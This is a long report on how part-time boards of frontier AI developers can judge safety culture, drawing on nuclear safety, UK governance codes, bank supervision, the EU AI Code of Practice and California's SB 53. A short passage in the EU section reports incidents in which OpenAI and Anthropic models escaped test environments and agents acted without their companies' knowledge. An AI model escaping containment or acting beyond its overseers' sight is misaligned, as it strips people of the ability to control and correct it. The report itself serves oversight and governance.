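# How boards can assess safety culture at AI developers

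## What safety culture is and who sits on AI developers' boards

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that determines how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it competes with other goals, such as a launch date or a sales target. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, and hospitals and railways have since adopted it. It also applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their staff regularly have to choose between testing a system for longer and moving on to the next one. The board of directors is accountable for those choices, but most directors work part-time, giving the company some days or weeks a year alongside other jobs, and many have no training in the technology.

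### From Chernobyl to a definition

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. Later that year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for civil nuclear energy, published a summary of its review of the accident. The summary, written by a panel of experts called the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), introduced the term "safety culture".

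INSAG returned to the accident in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), after more information had emerged. This time the panel put more weight on the reactor's design and less on the operators' mistakes. It still attributed the accident to deficient safety culture, but now at the plant and also "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations", in a passage that *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) reproduces.

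The panel set out what it meant by the term between those two reports, in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4. In the foreword, the agency's director general admitted that the meaning was still open to interpretation and that organisations had no guidance on how to assess safety culture. INSAG defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". INSAG meant the priority literally, and an operator's safety policy should put safety ahead of production and project schedules. Because attention should match significance, a company that spends as long on trivial faults as on grave ones also falls short of the definition.

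INSAG expected every operator to read this and reply, "But this is what we do already". It answered that attitudes are intangible but produce tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes themselves. An appendix lists more than a hundred questions for that purpose, meant to prompt self-examination and explicitly not to serve as a yes/no checklist. Examples include whether anyone can name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion, and whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available. The questions for research organisations fit AI developers most closely. One is whether researchers have a way to report findings that undermine an earlier safety analysis, and where they can appeal if the first person they tell does nothing.

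The IAEA's 2016 safety requirements, quoted in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), still repeat the definition almost word for word, with "protection and safety" in place of the reference to nuclear plants. But there have always been other definitions. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body, lists several, including the Confederation of British Industry's "The way we do things around here". *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* puts the number of distinct definitions above 51. Two assessors could therefore report on the same company's safety culture and be describing different things, so a board should choose a definition before it pays for an assessment.

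### Practices, values and assumptions

INSAG wrote for people who run or regulate nuclear plants, while Edgar Schein, a psychologist at MIT's Sloan School of Management, studied culture in organisations of every kind. In *Organizational Culture*, Schein (1990) argued that a group's culture is what it learns while solving its problems. When a solution works often enough, members stop seeing it as one option among several and teach it to newcomers as the correct way to think. He divided culture into three levels by how easily an observer can see them.

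The surface level of culture consists of practices, which Schein called artifacts. At an AI developer, these might include a launch checklist with a line for the safety team's signature. A visitor can easily confirm that somebody signed the checklist, but it is much harder to establish what the signature means. The signer may have the power to stop the launch, or may sign whatever arrives just before it. Schein (2010) gives the example of pyramids in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*. The Egyptians and the Maya both built them, but the Egyptian ones were tombs, while the Mayan ones were temples as well as tombs.

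The level below practices consists of the values that members state when asked. The chief executive of an AI developer might tell staff that the company will always delay a release rather than skip a test, and the safety policy might repeat the promise. Some stated values guide behaviour, while others are aspirations or rationalisations. Schein's example was Hewlett-Packard, which championed teamwork even though engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

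The deepest level consists of beliefs so settled that nobody states them. If an AI developer ships four models on schedule with some safety questions still open, and no harm follows, staff may come to assume that the launch date will not move and that testing has to fit into the time left. Most of them would reject that rule if they saw it written down, but it would still determine what happens to a tester who asks for two more weeks.

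A questionnaire can cover the upper two levels, practices (did your last project have a safety review?) and values (does your manager put safety ahead of deadlines?), but it does badly with assumptions. Schein pointed out that whoever writes the questions has to pick the topics in advance, and cannot know which ones matter in that company without first studying it more deeply. Respondents also cannot report beliefs they do not notice they hold. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a widely used hospital survey, is stricter and counts behaviour, values and competencies among the things that surveys generally fail to measure. The disagreement with Schein is probably smaller than it looks, since he claimed only that a survey records the values people profess. To uncover assumptions, he advised looking for mismatches between what members claim and what an observer sees, then working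 through them with insiders who want to help, which takes time and trust.

Researchers use the term "safety climate" for the part of culture that a survey can measure, which is what staff say at a given time about how their organisation treats safety. Climate can change quickly. Scores might rise in the month after a well-received speech or fall after redundancies, while the belief about launch dates stays the same. Schein regarded climate as a product of the underlying assumptions and warned against equating the two. Many researchers still use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably, so a director who receives a "culture score" should ask which one it measures.

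In Schein's account, any group with a shared history can develop a culture, so a single firm may contain several, and they may conflict. A young firm with little common history, or any firm with high turnover, may have no overall culture. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to figures that Zvi Mowshowitz took from its stock-market filing for his blog, thezvi. Its safety researchers and sales staff could have quite different habits, and a company-wide average would hide the difference.

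### The boards in late 2026

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells its models. The Foundation controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Directors of this type of company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed it, and set out its commitments in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025).

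Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the whole group develops and deploys its models. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also commits the nonprofit and the company to a contract that gives the committee an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its members.

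The committee has used its powers, according to its chair, Kolter. He testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring welcomed the testimony in Not For Private Gain (2026), but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an internal advisory group normally assesses each model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. An earlier board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later.

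Almost all of OpenAI's directors sit on both boards, which weakens the separation between them. Delaware's attorney general therefore required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, not sit on the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). For ten months Kolter was the only director who met this condition. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as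 a non-voting observer on the company's board, which is consistent with the Delaware condition.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, began trading on the stock market in November 2026 and has seven directors. The company added a trust to the usual corporate form and gave it a special class of shares, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

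Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. He also judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The same filing discloses a safety and risk committee of the board. Its members, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried, are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board, and Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That gives him experience of a heavily regulated industry in which mistakes kill people, but it doesn't prepare him to read an evaluation of a language model. The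 committee's power over releases is less clear than that of its counterpart at OpenAI, which has a written power to stop a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring release decisions to the board. Anthropic's trust can, however, change who the directors are.

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so Alphabet's part-time directors oversee it along with search, advertising and cloud computing. Meta has a conventional board, but its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of shareholder votes. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, controls that company.

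### How much time directors have

Not For Private Gain points out that only part-time board members serve on OpenAI's committee, and it reports finding no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Christiano keeps his government post, and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies. The foundation's notice of Christiano's appointment does not state how many hours the role requires, so outsiders can only guess at the workload.

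Suppose a director at Anthropic works thirty days a year and spends all of them talking to staff, ten people a day. The director would meet 300 people, about 6 per cent of the workforce, and have no time left to read board papers. No director could do even that, so nearly everything directors know about the company comes from documents and presentations that managers prepare.

### The proposal

INSAG's first question for the leadership of a nuclear operator is whether the corporate board has expertise in nuclear plant safety. Christiano brings the equivalent expertise in AI to OpenAI's committee, but few people have his background, and most directors of AI developers do not. This report therefore examines the proposal that directors who cannot check the technology should judge the culture that produces it. A director who cannot tell whether a test of a model was sound may still be able to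 find out whether the tester felt free to report a bad result.

The proposal assumes that culture affects safety and that directors can see it. Chernobyl was the original evidence that culture matters, but it is weak evidence on its own. Investigators who already know that an accident happened will usually find bad habits behind it, and a single disaster cannot show how many plants had the same habits but no accident.

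INSAG and Schein disagree about whether directors can see culture. INSAG held that attitudes leave signs an assessor can use. Schein thought the signs were easy to collect but dangerous to interpret without already knowing the assumptions behind them, which a part-time director seldom does. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, avoids this difficulty by writing that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A director sees more than the outside world does, but mostly what managers choose to show. If Schein is right, the board will need help from people who can spend months inside the company, or from staff willing to say what everyone there takes for granted.

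## What UK governance codes and bank supervisors ask a board to do about culture

Part-time directors in Britain had to assess company culture before anyone proposed that directors of AI developers do the same. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets governance standards for companies on the London stock market, has told boards to assess and monitor culture since 2018. Bank supervisors took up the subject after the 2008 financial crisis, using the term risk culture for an organisation's norms about taking, discussing and controlling risk. The FRC and bank supervisors had banks and retailers in mind, not AI developers, but their guidance sets out what a board can ask for, and the FRC's reviews show how boards respond when a regulator tells them to assess culture.

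### What the UK Code requires

The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) consists of broad Principles and Provisions that describe particular practices. Under Principle B, the board establishes the company's purpose, values and strategy and satisfies itself that the culture matches them. Directors also have to lead by example and promote the culture they want. Under Provision 2, the board should assess and monitor culture and "how the desired culture has been ...". The wording about embedding is new, according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*. Where behaviour or policy is out of line with the purpose, values and strategy, the board should seek assurance that management has taken corrective action. The annual report should explain what the board did.

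Under Provision 2, managers must fix a bad culture and the board checks that they have done so. The board decides how thoroughly to check, since "assurance" could mean a paragraph from the chief executive or a study by outsiders. *Briefing UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), from the Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, suggests its own members for this work. It describes internal audit, the department that tests a company's controls from within, carrying out independent assessments of culture for the board.

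Three more Provisions affect what a board can learn. Under Provision 5, the board should hear from staff through a director appointed from the workforce, a formal workforce panel or a designated part-time director, or explain its alternative. Under Provision 6, staff should be able to raise concerns in confidence, and anonymously if they wish, and the board should routinely review both the channel and the reports made through it. Under Provision 8, if a director's concern about management cannot be resolved, the board should record it in its minutes, and a part-time director who resigns over it should send the chair a written statement for the other directors.

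The Code leaves the content of the "desired culture" to the board and, unlike INSAG's definition of safety culture, gives safety no priority. A board could embed a culture of releasing products faster than anyone else in the industry, check on it every quarter and comply with Provision 2. A public benefit corporation has less freedom because its culture also has to match its purpose. Principle B groups purpose and strategy together, but a culture can't always fit both. An AI developer's purpose may call for a delay that its strategy penalises, and directors would have to decide whether staff should put purpose or strategy first before they could judge whether staff were doing so.

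### "Comply or explain", and who has to do it

The UK's Listing Rules require a listed company to state how it has applied the Principles. Under the "comply or explain" approach, it must either follow each Provision or publish its reasons for departing from it. For example, a company whose chief executive also chairs the board departs from Provision 9, but may continue to do so if it explains why. According to the FRC, a good explanation gives the background and rationale, describes the risks and how the company is reducing them, and states when the company intends to comply. Investors then judge the reasons, and if they find them weak, the FRC expects them to raise the matter with the company and hold the directors to account.

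The Code covers companies listed in London as commercial companies or closed-ended investment funds, wherever they are incorporated. Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic trade in the United States and OpenAI is not listed in London, so the Code binds none of them. Large private companies registered in Britain have a lighter duty. Those that have more than 2,000 employees or pass certain financial thresholds must publish a statement of their governance arrangements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate governance FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies*. Many of them use the voluntary Wates Principles, the first of which also concerns the fit between culture and purpose. An AI developer's British subsidiary could fall under this rule if it grew large enough, but its statement would describe its own board rather than the parent's, where the part-time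 directors who oversee the whole group sit.

"Comply or explain" would also work poorly at some developers if it did apply, because it relies on shareholders being able to punish a bad explanation by voting against directors. At Meta and Anthropic, founders control most of the votes, so outside investors could object to a thin paragraph about culture but could not outvote the founders.

Any company may adopt the Code voluntarily, and the FRC reports that many do. A safety committee could take Provision 2 as its own standard and report on it each year without waiting for a law.

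### Where the FRC suggests boards look

The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), which it last updated in November 2026, is optional even for London-listed companies. The FRC advises boards to begin by setting a benchmark, a description of the culture now, and to measure later readings against it. It then names sources of evidence, and recommends mixing numbers with accounts from people so that the board does not form a view from partial information:

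- data analytics, including on training
- diversity and inclusion initiatives
- decisions on recruitment, reward and promotion
- the use of non-disclosure agreements
- whistleblowing, grievance and speak-up arrangements, and what they have found
- employee surveys and direct conversations with staff
- the board's own contact with senior managers and the workforce
- health and safety incidents and near misses
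- how promptly the company pays suppliers
- attitudes to regulators, internal audit and employees
- staff turnover, absence and exit interviews

Some of these, such as prompt payment of suppliers, have little to do with whether a tester can delay a model. Non-disclosure agreements probably matter more at an AI developer than at most companies, because departing researchers are among the few people who both understand the technology and have seen how managers treated a warning. A board could ask how many leavers signed such an agreement, what it stopped them from discussing, and who decided that they should sign.

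The FRC also lists thirteen signs of a possible culture problem, including a dominant chief executive, overambitious targets, high turnover, lack of openness to challenge, misaligned incentives and fear of speaking up. Several would fit a fast-growing technology company in ordinary times, so a director who treated each one as a warning would soon start ignoring them. The list also includes "sub-cultures", but if Schein is right that these are normal, a separate culture in the safety team is weak evidence of trouble. A director would learn more by finding out what happens when the safety team's habits conflict with the product team's.

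Much of the guidance consists of questions for boards to put to themselves. Some sound like a conversation starter for an away-day, such as what kind of culture a company in the sector will need in ten years. Others have answers that a director can check:

- How does the company decide key promotions?
- What action does it take against top performers who do not uphold its values?
- What evidence is there that the chief executive takes criticism and lets others make decisions?
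- When managers find a cultural problem, do they look for its cause as well as what went wrong?
- Does internal audit have the independence and the mandate to review culture?

The FRC gives the chief executive the task of embedding the culture and keeping the board informed of progress, but it also lists a dominant chief executive as a warning sign. A board that relied on those reports would depend on the chief executive to disclose their own failings. The Chartered IIA instead reads the Code as making the board itself responsible for embedding the culture, which at least makes it harder for directors to wait for the chief executive's reports.

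### Does the guidance produce boilerplate?

Critics argue that soft rules of this kind produce boilerplate that a company can print without having done anything. The FRC's annual reviews can help test this, because each year its staff read the annual reports of 100 randomly chosen companies. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), which covered reports under the 2018 version of the Code, gives the critics a good deal of support.

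Most companies in the sample reported that their culture was in line with their purpose and strategy, but several did so by repeating the Code's wording. Many wrote in generic terms about embedding their culture, and the majority made general references to promoting it without naming anything directors had done. Seventy-five companies reported that board members had met staff face to face, but only 25 gave any detail of the discussions or what staff said. Some of the feedback reported was only that employees liked working there. Sixty companies had a designated part-time director for contact with the workforce, and 16 of them did not mention whether that person had met any employees during the year. *Governance reporting* (2025), by the accountants' body ICAEW, concluded in its headline that culture remained weak.

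The FRC also found companies that reported more. The board of Haleon, which makes consumer health products, reviewed the company's culture under five headings and drew up a plan with milestones and measures of success. Directors of the medical device maker Smith+Nephew held five listening sessions with staff, and the company analysed 4,346 written comments from its employee survey. Smith+Nephew's page on culture ends with outcomes, including an engagement score of 92 per cent, and the FRC cites it as an example of reporting on outcomes. The page is a full account by the standards of the sample, but every outcome on it is positive, so a reader could not tell whether the directors had found any problems.

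The new wording has had little effect so far. The FRC published its first review under the 2024 Code in November 2026, and Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) summarises it. Many companies described initiatives to support culture, but often addressed single attributes and did not explain how the board embeds and monitors the culture as a whole. This is similar to the previous year's complaint. One year is a short time in which to judge a revised code, and companies usually copy their annual report from the previous one.

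The share of companies disclosing a departure from at least one Provision rose from 25 per cent in the 2025 review to 39 per cent in the 2026 review. The common departures in both years concerned matters that outsiders can check, such as how long the chair had served. Provision 2, which covers monitoring culture, was not among them. Hardly any boards seem willing to say that they do not monitor culture, and the Provision is loose enough that none has to.

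Provision 29, on internal controls, requires boards to declare whether their most important controls work. The first declarations will appear in annual reports in 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) notes that a number of companies had already disclosed weaknesses while preparing for it. Companies will apparently admit a fault in public when the question is narrow. If so, a safety committee would learn more from managers by asking how many safety reviews finished after the launch decision than by asking whether the culture is aligned.

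All of this evidence comes from what companies publish, which may not reflect what their boards did. A board might have studied culture seriously and then let its lawyers cut the account to two bland sentences, since a public admission can hurt the share price or be used in a lawsuit. Another might have published a polished page after doing very little. The reviews therefore show that the Code produces boilerplate in annual reports, but not how many boards failed to examine culture. Directors of an AI developer are unlikely to learn how other boards judge culture by reading their reports.

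### The four indicators of risk culture

Bank supervisors can visit, demand documents and interview staff, so a bank's board has to satisfy someone who sees more than the annual report. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the largest economies coordinate financial regulation, published guidance to help supervisors assess risk culture. It set out four indicators, which the right-hand column below applies to an AI developer.

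| Indicator | What supervisors look for at a bank | An equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Directors and senior managers behave as the bank's stated values require | The chief executive accepts a delay when a safety test fails |
| Accountability | Staff at every level know which risks they answer for | A named person answers for each decision to release a model |
| Effective communication and challenge | Staff question decisions, and managers consider other views | A junior tester can dispute a result before the launch meeting |
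| Incentives | Pay and promotion reward careful handling of risk | Bonuses do not depend on meeting the launch date |

The FSB told supervisors to consider the indicators together and not to use them as a checklist. A bank can do well on three of the four and still fail because of the other. For example, staff may feel free to object, but the bank may promote only people who don't. Success can also weaken all four at once, as an official inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found in 2018. The FSB has no legal power over banks, and its guidance takes effect only where a national supervisor uses it. The guidance does not legally apply to AI developers.

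Incentives are the indicator that a part-time director can most easily check, because a board committee usually approves senior pay. They are also where British boards have done least. *Governance is growing but is it growing in the right places* (2025), a report by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, found that 13 per cent of the companies it surveyed used culture as a measure in annual bonuses and 6 per cent in long-term incentive plans. The low figures are defensible, because a bonus tied to a culture score gives managers a reason to raise the score, perhaps by pressuring staff before the survey. A safer approach at an AI developer would be to read the existing bonus scheme and remove whatever rewards staff for skipping a test.

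### Named people: the Senior Managers Regime and the whistleblowers' champion

The Code makes the whole board responsible for culture, and shared duties are easy to neglect. When the UK's Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016, regulators divided the duty between individuals. A part-time director, normally the chair, became responsible for leading the board's work on developing the firm's culture, and an executive, normally the chief executive, for adopting that culture in day-to-day management. The regulators held documents naming both people, and could take action against a senior manager who had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the manager's area.

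EU banking law now similarly requires banks to write a statement of each senior manager's duties and a map of how those duties fit together. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains how to do this in guidelines that it finalised in late 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026). An AI developer's board could easily adopt the idea by writing down which director leads on culture and which executive is accountable for it. The board could dismiss the executive, but it would not have a regulator's power to punish either person.

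In 2016, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, also introduced rules requiring larger banks and insurers to appoint a part-time director as whistleblowers' champion. The champion oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, including the protection of staff from retaliation, but does not have to handle cases personally. At least once a year, the board must receive a report on how the arrangements are working. A firm must also tell the FCA if it loses an employment tribunal case to a whistleblower who claimed mistreatment.

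Much of this resembles Provision 6 of the Code, but the FCA's version is a rule and makes a named person responsible. The role is narrow enough for a director without technical training, because the work is to find out whether staff trust the channel and what happened to those who used it. These rules don't require an AI developer to appoint a champion unless it also owns a bank or an insurer. If a developer appointed one voluntarily, the champion would normally depend on the company's compliance or legal staff for the annual report, and those staff may have handled the cases that went wrong.

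### The European Central Bank's guide

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In July 2024 it opened a consultation on a draft guide to governance and risk culture (ECB, 2024), which ran until 16 October, with a final version to follow. The ECB argued that poor decision-making can lead a bank to take more risk than it can control and eventually endanger its capital. According to the law firm Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the ECB regards weak governance and risk culture as an early warning of trouble, and in extreme cases as its root cause. After years of attention to the subject, the ECB still considered that banks' progress had "not generally been sufficient".

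The ECB has since lowered the standing of all its guidance of this type. On 26 June 2026, after reviewing about 130 supervisory publications, it announced that it was discontinuing around 40 and revising several others. It also stated that its supervisory expectations are non-binding, and that a bank's departure from them should not by itself trigger action. A supervisor with a concern must connect it to the law and to the risks at the particular bank. EU RegCORE's *ECB-SSM Redraws The Boundary Between Prudential Rules And Supervisory Expectations* argues that the documents had piled up until they worked as an extra layer of rules, and that the ECB is not lowering its standards.

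Every text on risk culture that a euro-area bank now works from is advisory. The A&O Shearman summary describes the EBA's guidelines in similar terms. They do not bind banks in law, but banks have to make every effort to comply, and the EBA dropped a prescriptive list of indicators for monitoring diversity and inclusion after firms complained about the draft. A bank takes such advice seriously because the supervisor that gives it will review the bank again next year and has wide powers over its business. An AI developer's board that adopted the ECB's expectations would have no such supervisor, except to the extent that AI law provides an equivalent.

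### How the Dutch central bank watches boards at work

The guidance so far tells directors or supervisors what to look for. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), also developed a method for assessing it. Around 2011 it began hiring organisational psychologists and other behavioural specialists to work alongside its bank supervisors. Its 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, describes their approach.

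1. The team picks a narrow subject, such as how a bank's executive board takes strategic decisions. It does not set out to measure the culture of the whole bank.
2. It reads minutes, board papers and other documents, and forms first ideas about what might be going wrong.
3. It may survey a wider group of staff, to learn whether people lower down recognise the picture that the leaders give.
4. It interviews members of the group one at a time, and asks them to describe real decisions in detail: who spoke, who disagreed, what changed as a result.
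5. Its members sit in on a meeting and record behaviour. They note who interrupts whom, whether the chair closes a discussion early, and whether an objection ever alters the outcome.
6. The team compares its sources and looks for patterns that recur across them. From the behaviour it works back to the relations within the group, and from there to the beliefs that keep the pattern going.
7. It presents the patterns to the board, explains the risk that they create, and asks for changes. The supervisors follow up later.

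A team using this method on an AI developer's launch meetings might notice that the safety lead always speaks last, after the head of product has announced the date, and that no objection delayed a launch in eight sets of minutes. In interviews, the safety lead might say that serious problems are settled beforehand, while the testers say they have stopped raising them. Each of these facts would prove little alone, but together they form a pattern that the company could change, for example by having the safety lead speak first.

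DNB works from behaviour to belief, which is close to what Schein advised. This meets part of his objection to questionnaires, because the team does not have to decide every topic in advance. But people behave better when a supervisor is in the room, and one psychologist could interpret a silence as fear while another interprets it as agreement. The method also covers one small group at a time, so the result for an executive board does not transfer to a research team. Finding out whether the assessments made banks safer would require comparing the assessed banks with similar banks that DNB did not assess.

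DNB can insist on access to the banks it supervises, but it does not supervise AI developers. A safety committee has no such legal power but could authorise the same work by hiring the psychologists and opening the launch meetings to them. Directors may find it harder to let the team watch the committee's own meetings, where a pattern of deferring to the chief executive would do the most damage.

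### The Banking Standards Board's survey

British banks tried to learn about culture by comparing themselves with one another. In 2015, after scandals that included the rigging of the Libor interest rate, the industry set up the Banking Standards Board, a voluntary body funded by its member firms. From 2016 it surveyed tens of thousands of the firms' staff every year. It asked staff at every firm the same set of about three dozen questions, on topics such as honesty, openness, accountability and shared purpose. One question was whether it was hard to get ahead in the firm without bending one's ethical standards. It also ran focus groups and interviews to find out the reasons for the scores.

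Each firm received its own results and could see how it compared with the rest, while the public saw only figures for the whole group. Individual results were kept private because a bank that expected to be named in a public ranking would have had reason to stay out or to coach its staff. This also meant that a firm with poor results came under pressure only from its own board.

The Banking Standards Board had no power to make a firm join, answer its questions or change anything. It became the Financial Services Culture Board in 2021, to reflect a wider membership, and closed in 2023. A voluntary comparison of firms lasts only as long as they are willing to pay for it, and those with the worst scores have the least reason to pay.

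Frontier developers have no equivalent body, and if they set one up, they would need to change the design. The sample included dozens of banks, so nobody outside could tell which firm had lowered the average. With only about half a dozen frontier developers, a published average would reveal much about each of them, and a member that knew its own score could make a fair guess at the others'.

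## What AI law and the developers' own policies give a board to work with

The guidance for banks and listed companies does not bind AI developers, but newer rules written for AI address some of the same issues. An EU code of practice asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture, and a California law requires the largest ones to show their directors certain staff warnings every quarter. Several developers have also published promises to employees who raise concerns. Much of this material records what a company has committed to do, so directors have to pick out the parts that show what staff and managers did.

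### The EU Code's measure on risk culture

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Culture appears in Measure 8.3 of the safety and security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories undertake to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that the people who manage systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure gives seven examples of indicators:

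- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives and independence discourage risk staff from taking excessive risks and encourage unbiased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
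- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
- The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

Tone, challenge and incentives match three of the four indicators that the FSB gave bank supervisors. The survey and the reporting channels are more useful to a part-time director because they leave records, although a large number of reports can mean either that staff trust the channel or that the company has many problems.

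The measure is weaker than the list suggests. Its indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could leave out the survey and still claim to have met the measure. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats the annual notice and the ban on retaliation as commitments signatories have made, but a company's lawyers could reasonably read these as examples only. A board can settle the matter for its own company by adopting all seven indicators as policy.

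Two neighbouring measures help directors more than their titles suggest. Measure 8.1 covers responsibilities, and a company is presumed to meet it if:

1. a board committee or a suitable independent body oversees systemic risk;
2. executives who run research or products answer for the risks that their work creates;
3. at least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors those risks;
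4. someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole arrangement is adequate.

Under Measure 8.2, the board and senior executives oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A director who cannot judge a safety test can still ask how much computing time the testers requested before the last release and how much they got.

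### Who signed, and what changed in August 2026

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the culture measure. Meta declined to sign and has to comply with the Act by other means. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information.

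The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes one set of questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another about training data and copyright, but none about risk culture.

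In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese news site ECO, reports that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Her remark points to a limit on any assessment of culture, because even staff who feel free to speak up can report only what they have noticed.

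Regulators therefore seem more likely to examine a developer's safety culture after an incident than under Measure 8.3. The measure may still help a board, because signatories must keep track of their processes and key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. A director can ask what the company would send if the AI Office asked about Measure 8.3 tomorrow. If managers would have to write it from scratch, they have probably not been checking.

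### California's whistleblower section

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblowing rules are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces.

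The section protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

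A large developer must also run an internal channel, which works as follows:

1. A covered employee who believes in good faith that there is such a danger or breach reports it, anonymously if they wish.
2. The company sends the reporter an update every month on the state of its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.
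4. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply to that person.

Directors rarely have a legal guarantee of seeing staff warnings. The statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, so a director who receives only a count has good grounds to ask to see them. At OpenAI, Kolter has a right to the same information as the company's directors, so he should receive these reports too, and he could usefully confirm that he does.

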